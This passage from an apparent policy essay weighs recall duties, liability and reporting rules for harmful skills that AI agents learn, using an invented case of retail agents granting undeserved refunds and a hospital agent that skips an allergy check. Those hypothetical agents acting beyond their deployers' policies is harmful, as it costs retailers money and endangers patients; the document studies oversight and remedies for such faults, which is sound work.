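A compromise would require the provider to supply a working replacement within a fixed period, such as two weeks, and to charge a lower fee if it misses the deadline. An earlier safe version would often be enough. The provider should also return any derived skills that pass its tests. The contract or a court can decide separately who bears the losses from undeserved refunds.

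### Dividing the work

A skill registry is a service through which people publish skills for others to install. It differs from a provider's own library because the company that runs it may not have written or tested any of the skills. The duties could fall as follows:

| Who | Main duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Keep lineage, test shared skills, look for faults, disable hosted copies, notify deployers | It knows the agent best and controls the hosted copies |
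| Deployer | State its rules clearly, check results, report faults, remove copies on its own machines | It knows which refunds it owes |
| Skill registry | Keep version numbers, block recalled skills, pass warnings to everyone who downloaded them | It handles every upload and download |
| Open-source developer | Give a contact address, keep a version history, publish warnings | It usually has no list of users |
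| Individual user | Report obvious faults and not deliberately teach the agent to cause harm | Users have the least knowledge and few records |

The company that provides an agent may not have made the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues point out that the provider and the model's maker can have different legal duties. The provider should deal with a harmful skill file, but if a harmful habit is in the model's weights, only the model's maker may be able to correct it.

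Some changes involve both provider and deployer. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Its staff use settings provided by the vendor to reweight the criteria and lower the score needed for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy.

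A sensible division would make the vendor test the full range of settings it offers and make the retailer responsible for going beyond that range. The vendor should also retest existing skills whenever it changes the model, because models can respond very differently to the same written lesson. CERRE warns that a low threshold for treating deployers as providers could give many ordinary companies the heavy duties of providers of high-risk systems. Assigning specific tasks avoids this, because a retailer can be responsible for checking its refunds without having to assess the whole agent.

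Open-source developers should have lighter duties, since anyone can copy their work without telling them. A company that includes a free skill in a paid agent should take on the provider's duties for it. Otherwise a volunteer would bear the risk of a skill the company earns money from.

Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they intentionally change a model to do something illegal. But such users may be hard to find or unable to pay, and the developer may have made the change too easy. Users who mean no harm could not test an agent competently, so giving them a duty to test it would be pointless.

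### Could something else replace recalls?

Limits set in advance could prevent some harm. Nannini and colleagues discuss restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model, where nothing the model learns can change them. In the refund case, the payment system could check each request against the order date, the delivery record and the retailer's policy, and refuse payments that don't qualify. The agent might still learn to offer undeserved refunds, but the payment system would not pay them.

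This is probably the best protection against the refund skill, and it needs no regulator. But it works only for rules that someone can write down and a computer can check. A retailer may want its agent to make exceptions, such as a refund for a regular customer whose parcel arrived the day after a wedding. Allowing more exceptions gives the agent more room to learn a bad habit. A daily limit on these refunds would at least reduce the losses.

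Human approval can catch faults that nobody anticipated, because a reviewer can reject anything that looks wrong. But if the agents at all 400 retailers each wrote one new skill a day and each review took 15 minutes, the provider would need about 13 full-time reviewers. If only five skills a day were candidates for the shared library, one person could review them in just over an hour. Approval is therefore realistic for shared skills and much harder for private ones. Reviewers can still easily approve a short, reasonable-looking lesson that causes harm in a different situation.

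Supporters of liability can argue that companies will choose the cheapest precautions themselves if they have to pay for the damage. Herbosch thinks AI agents need targeted changes to liability law rather than a new system, because they have much in common with traditional products. For example, courts already deal with uncertainty about causes in medical cases where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch also proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A similar argument might cover an agent that learned from ratings its provider should have known were misleading.

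Liability is flexible and compensates victims, which a recall usually doesn't. But liability works poorly for losses that people don't notice or that are too small to take to court, and it does little to warn other deployers. Victims also need records to prove what the agent learned. Liability and recall duties work better together, since a recall limits further damage and its records help people prove their claims.

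A law can also regulate the company instead of the product. Regulators could require providers to have an incident team, practise recalls and protect employees who report problems. Officials would then not need to assess thousands of changing agents. Wilf-Townsend warns, however, that rules on how a company develops its models lose much of their effect if the important changes come after release. The rules would therefore have to cover what the company does for as long as an agent is in use. To test the company's procedures and records together, a regulator could choose a harmless skill at random and give the provider 24 hours to name everyone who had loaded it.

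Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend argues that this measure becomes less reliable if users can add abilities later. For learned skills, testing what an agent can do before and after it learns them would be more useful, though it takes more work than checking a single number.

### Objections to a recall duty

The law can treat a faulty skill like a faulty part of an agent, because the provider sells an agent that acts on the skill's instructions. Carmakers already recall vehicles when only the software is wrong. Critics may object that a skill is not a product, since it can be a page of instructions and the law doesn't normally require recalls of written advice. But a blog post on how to handle complaints would remain ordinary writing only until a company made it available for agents to load.

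Small developers have a stronger complaint, because connecting systems, answering questions and testing old skills take staff time. Registries could do part of this work by automatically assigning version numbers and keeping download lists. An exemption based on company size would be risky, because one person can publish a skill that thousands of agents use. Increasing the duties with the number of deployers would be better, so that an experiment with three users needs little more than a version history.

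Remote removal could also give providers too much power. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the customers, but the deletion caused outrage and its chief executive apologised. A provider with similar access to retailers' agents could disable a rival's skill or push customers towards a more expensive version.

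The law could limit remote removal of a skill to specified dangers, require an independent record of each removal and let deployers appeal. If the agent runs on a retailer's own computers, the provider could send a warning and a removal program but leave the retailer to run it, unless the danger is immediate. This protects retailers' independence, but some retailers will ignore the warning, as owners of recalled household goods often do.

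A provider may also fix a skill overnight and never mention it. The retailer would not know to check for earlier losses, and the regulator could not see whether the same fault kept returning. Providers should therefore give notice even when repair is automatic. But retailers that receive fifty notices a week will soon stop reading them, so providers should send individual notices only for faults that could have affected money, access or decisions about people, and put other changes in a public list.

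The hardest objection to a reporting duty is that it may discourage companies from looking for anything to report. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, which angered police and drew unfavourable headlines. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic's example shows that companies sometimes look anyway, but it is weak evidence of what less cautious companies would do.

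A law could reduce this problem by requiring searches at set intervals and penalising companies that skip them. It could lower penalties for companies that promptly find and report their own faults. It could also start the reporting period when a company should reasonably have found the fault, so that ignorance would offer less protection. Courts would then have to decide how thorough a search should have been, which would be difficult at first.

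### Three designs for the refund case

The effect of these choices is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the agents at all 120 retailers in the invented case start granting undeserved refunds on the same day, and each retailer loses €200 a day. A monthly comparison of refunds with delivery records would reveal the problem on day 30. Without one, a retailer first complains on day 90. Three possible legal systems would apply:

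| | Serious-harm law | Shared-skill law | Liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills covered | Those that could cause injury or violate basic rights | Those that several customers' agents can load | Any that cause a loss for which a court allows claims |
| Duty to look | None | Monthly check of results | None |
| First notice | To the regulator within 15 days of discovery | To affected deployers and the regulator within 72 hours of discovery | None |
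| Who can force removal | Regulator | Regulator, with a hearing within two days | Court |
| Remedy | Make the agent safe | Remove the skill and its harmful descendants, and supply a replacement | Compensation for proven losses |

The serious-harm law exempts the refund skill because it costs retailers only money. By the time of the complaint, they have lost €2.16 million. The provider may delete the skill named in the complaint from its hosted agents to keep its customers happy, but the law doesn't require it to look further. If it stops there, 37 retailers still have the skill or its harmful descendants, and together they may keep losing up to €7,400 a day.

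The shared-skill law leads to a much earlier recall. The retailers lose €720,000 before the monthly check finds the fault. The provider disables the skill and its descendants on its own servers that day and writes to the 10 self-hosted retailers. If they take two weeks to remove everything, they lose another €28,000.

With liability alone, losses again reach €2.16 million by day 90. The retailer that complained can claim €18,000, and the provider has good reason to remove every harmful skill it hosts. But the provider has less reason to warn the other 119 retailers, since each warning may lead to another claim. If ten retailers claim and win, they recover €180,000, and the other 110 bear the remaining €1.98 million.

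Most of the difference comes from the monthly check, which saves €1.44 million by finding the fault 60 days sooner. Writing to the 10 self-hosted retailers after three days instead of 15 saves only €24,000. The result depends on the check working the first time. If the check didn't catch the skill until day 90, the shared-skill law would still require removal of the derived skills and a warning to the self-hosted retailers, but it would lose its main advantage. A payment system that enforced the refund policy would have prevented most of the losses under any of the three.

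The ranking changes if a single hospital's agent learns to skip an allergy check before suggesting a drug. The shared-skill law doesn't apply, because no other customer has that skill. The serious-harm law requires a report and a correction as soon as the provider discovers the fault, even if no patient has taken the wrong drug. Liability provides compensation only after someone has been hurt.
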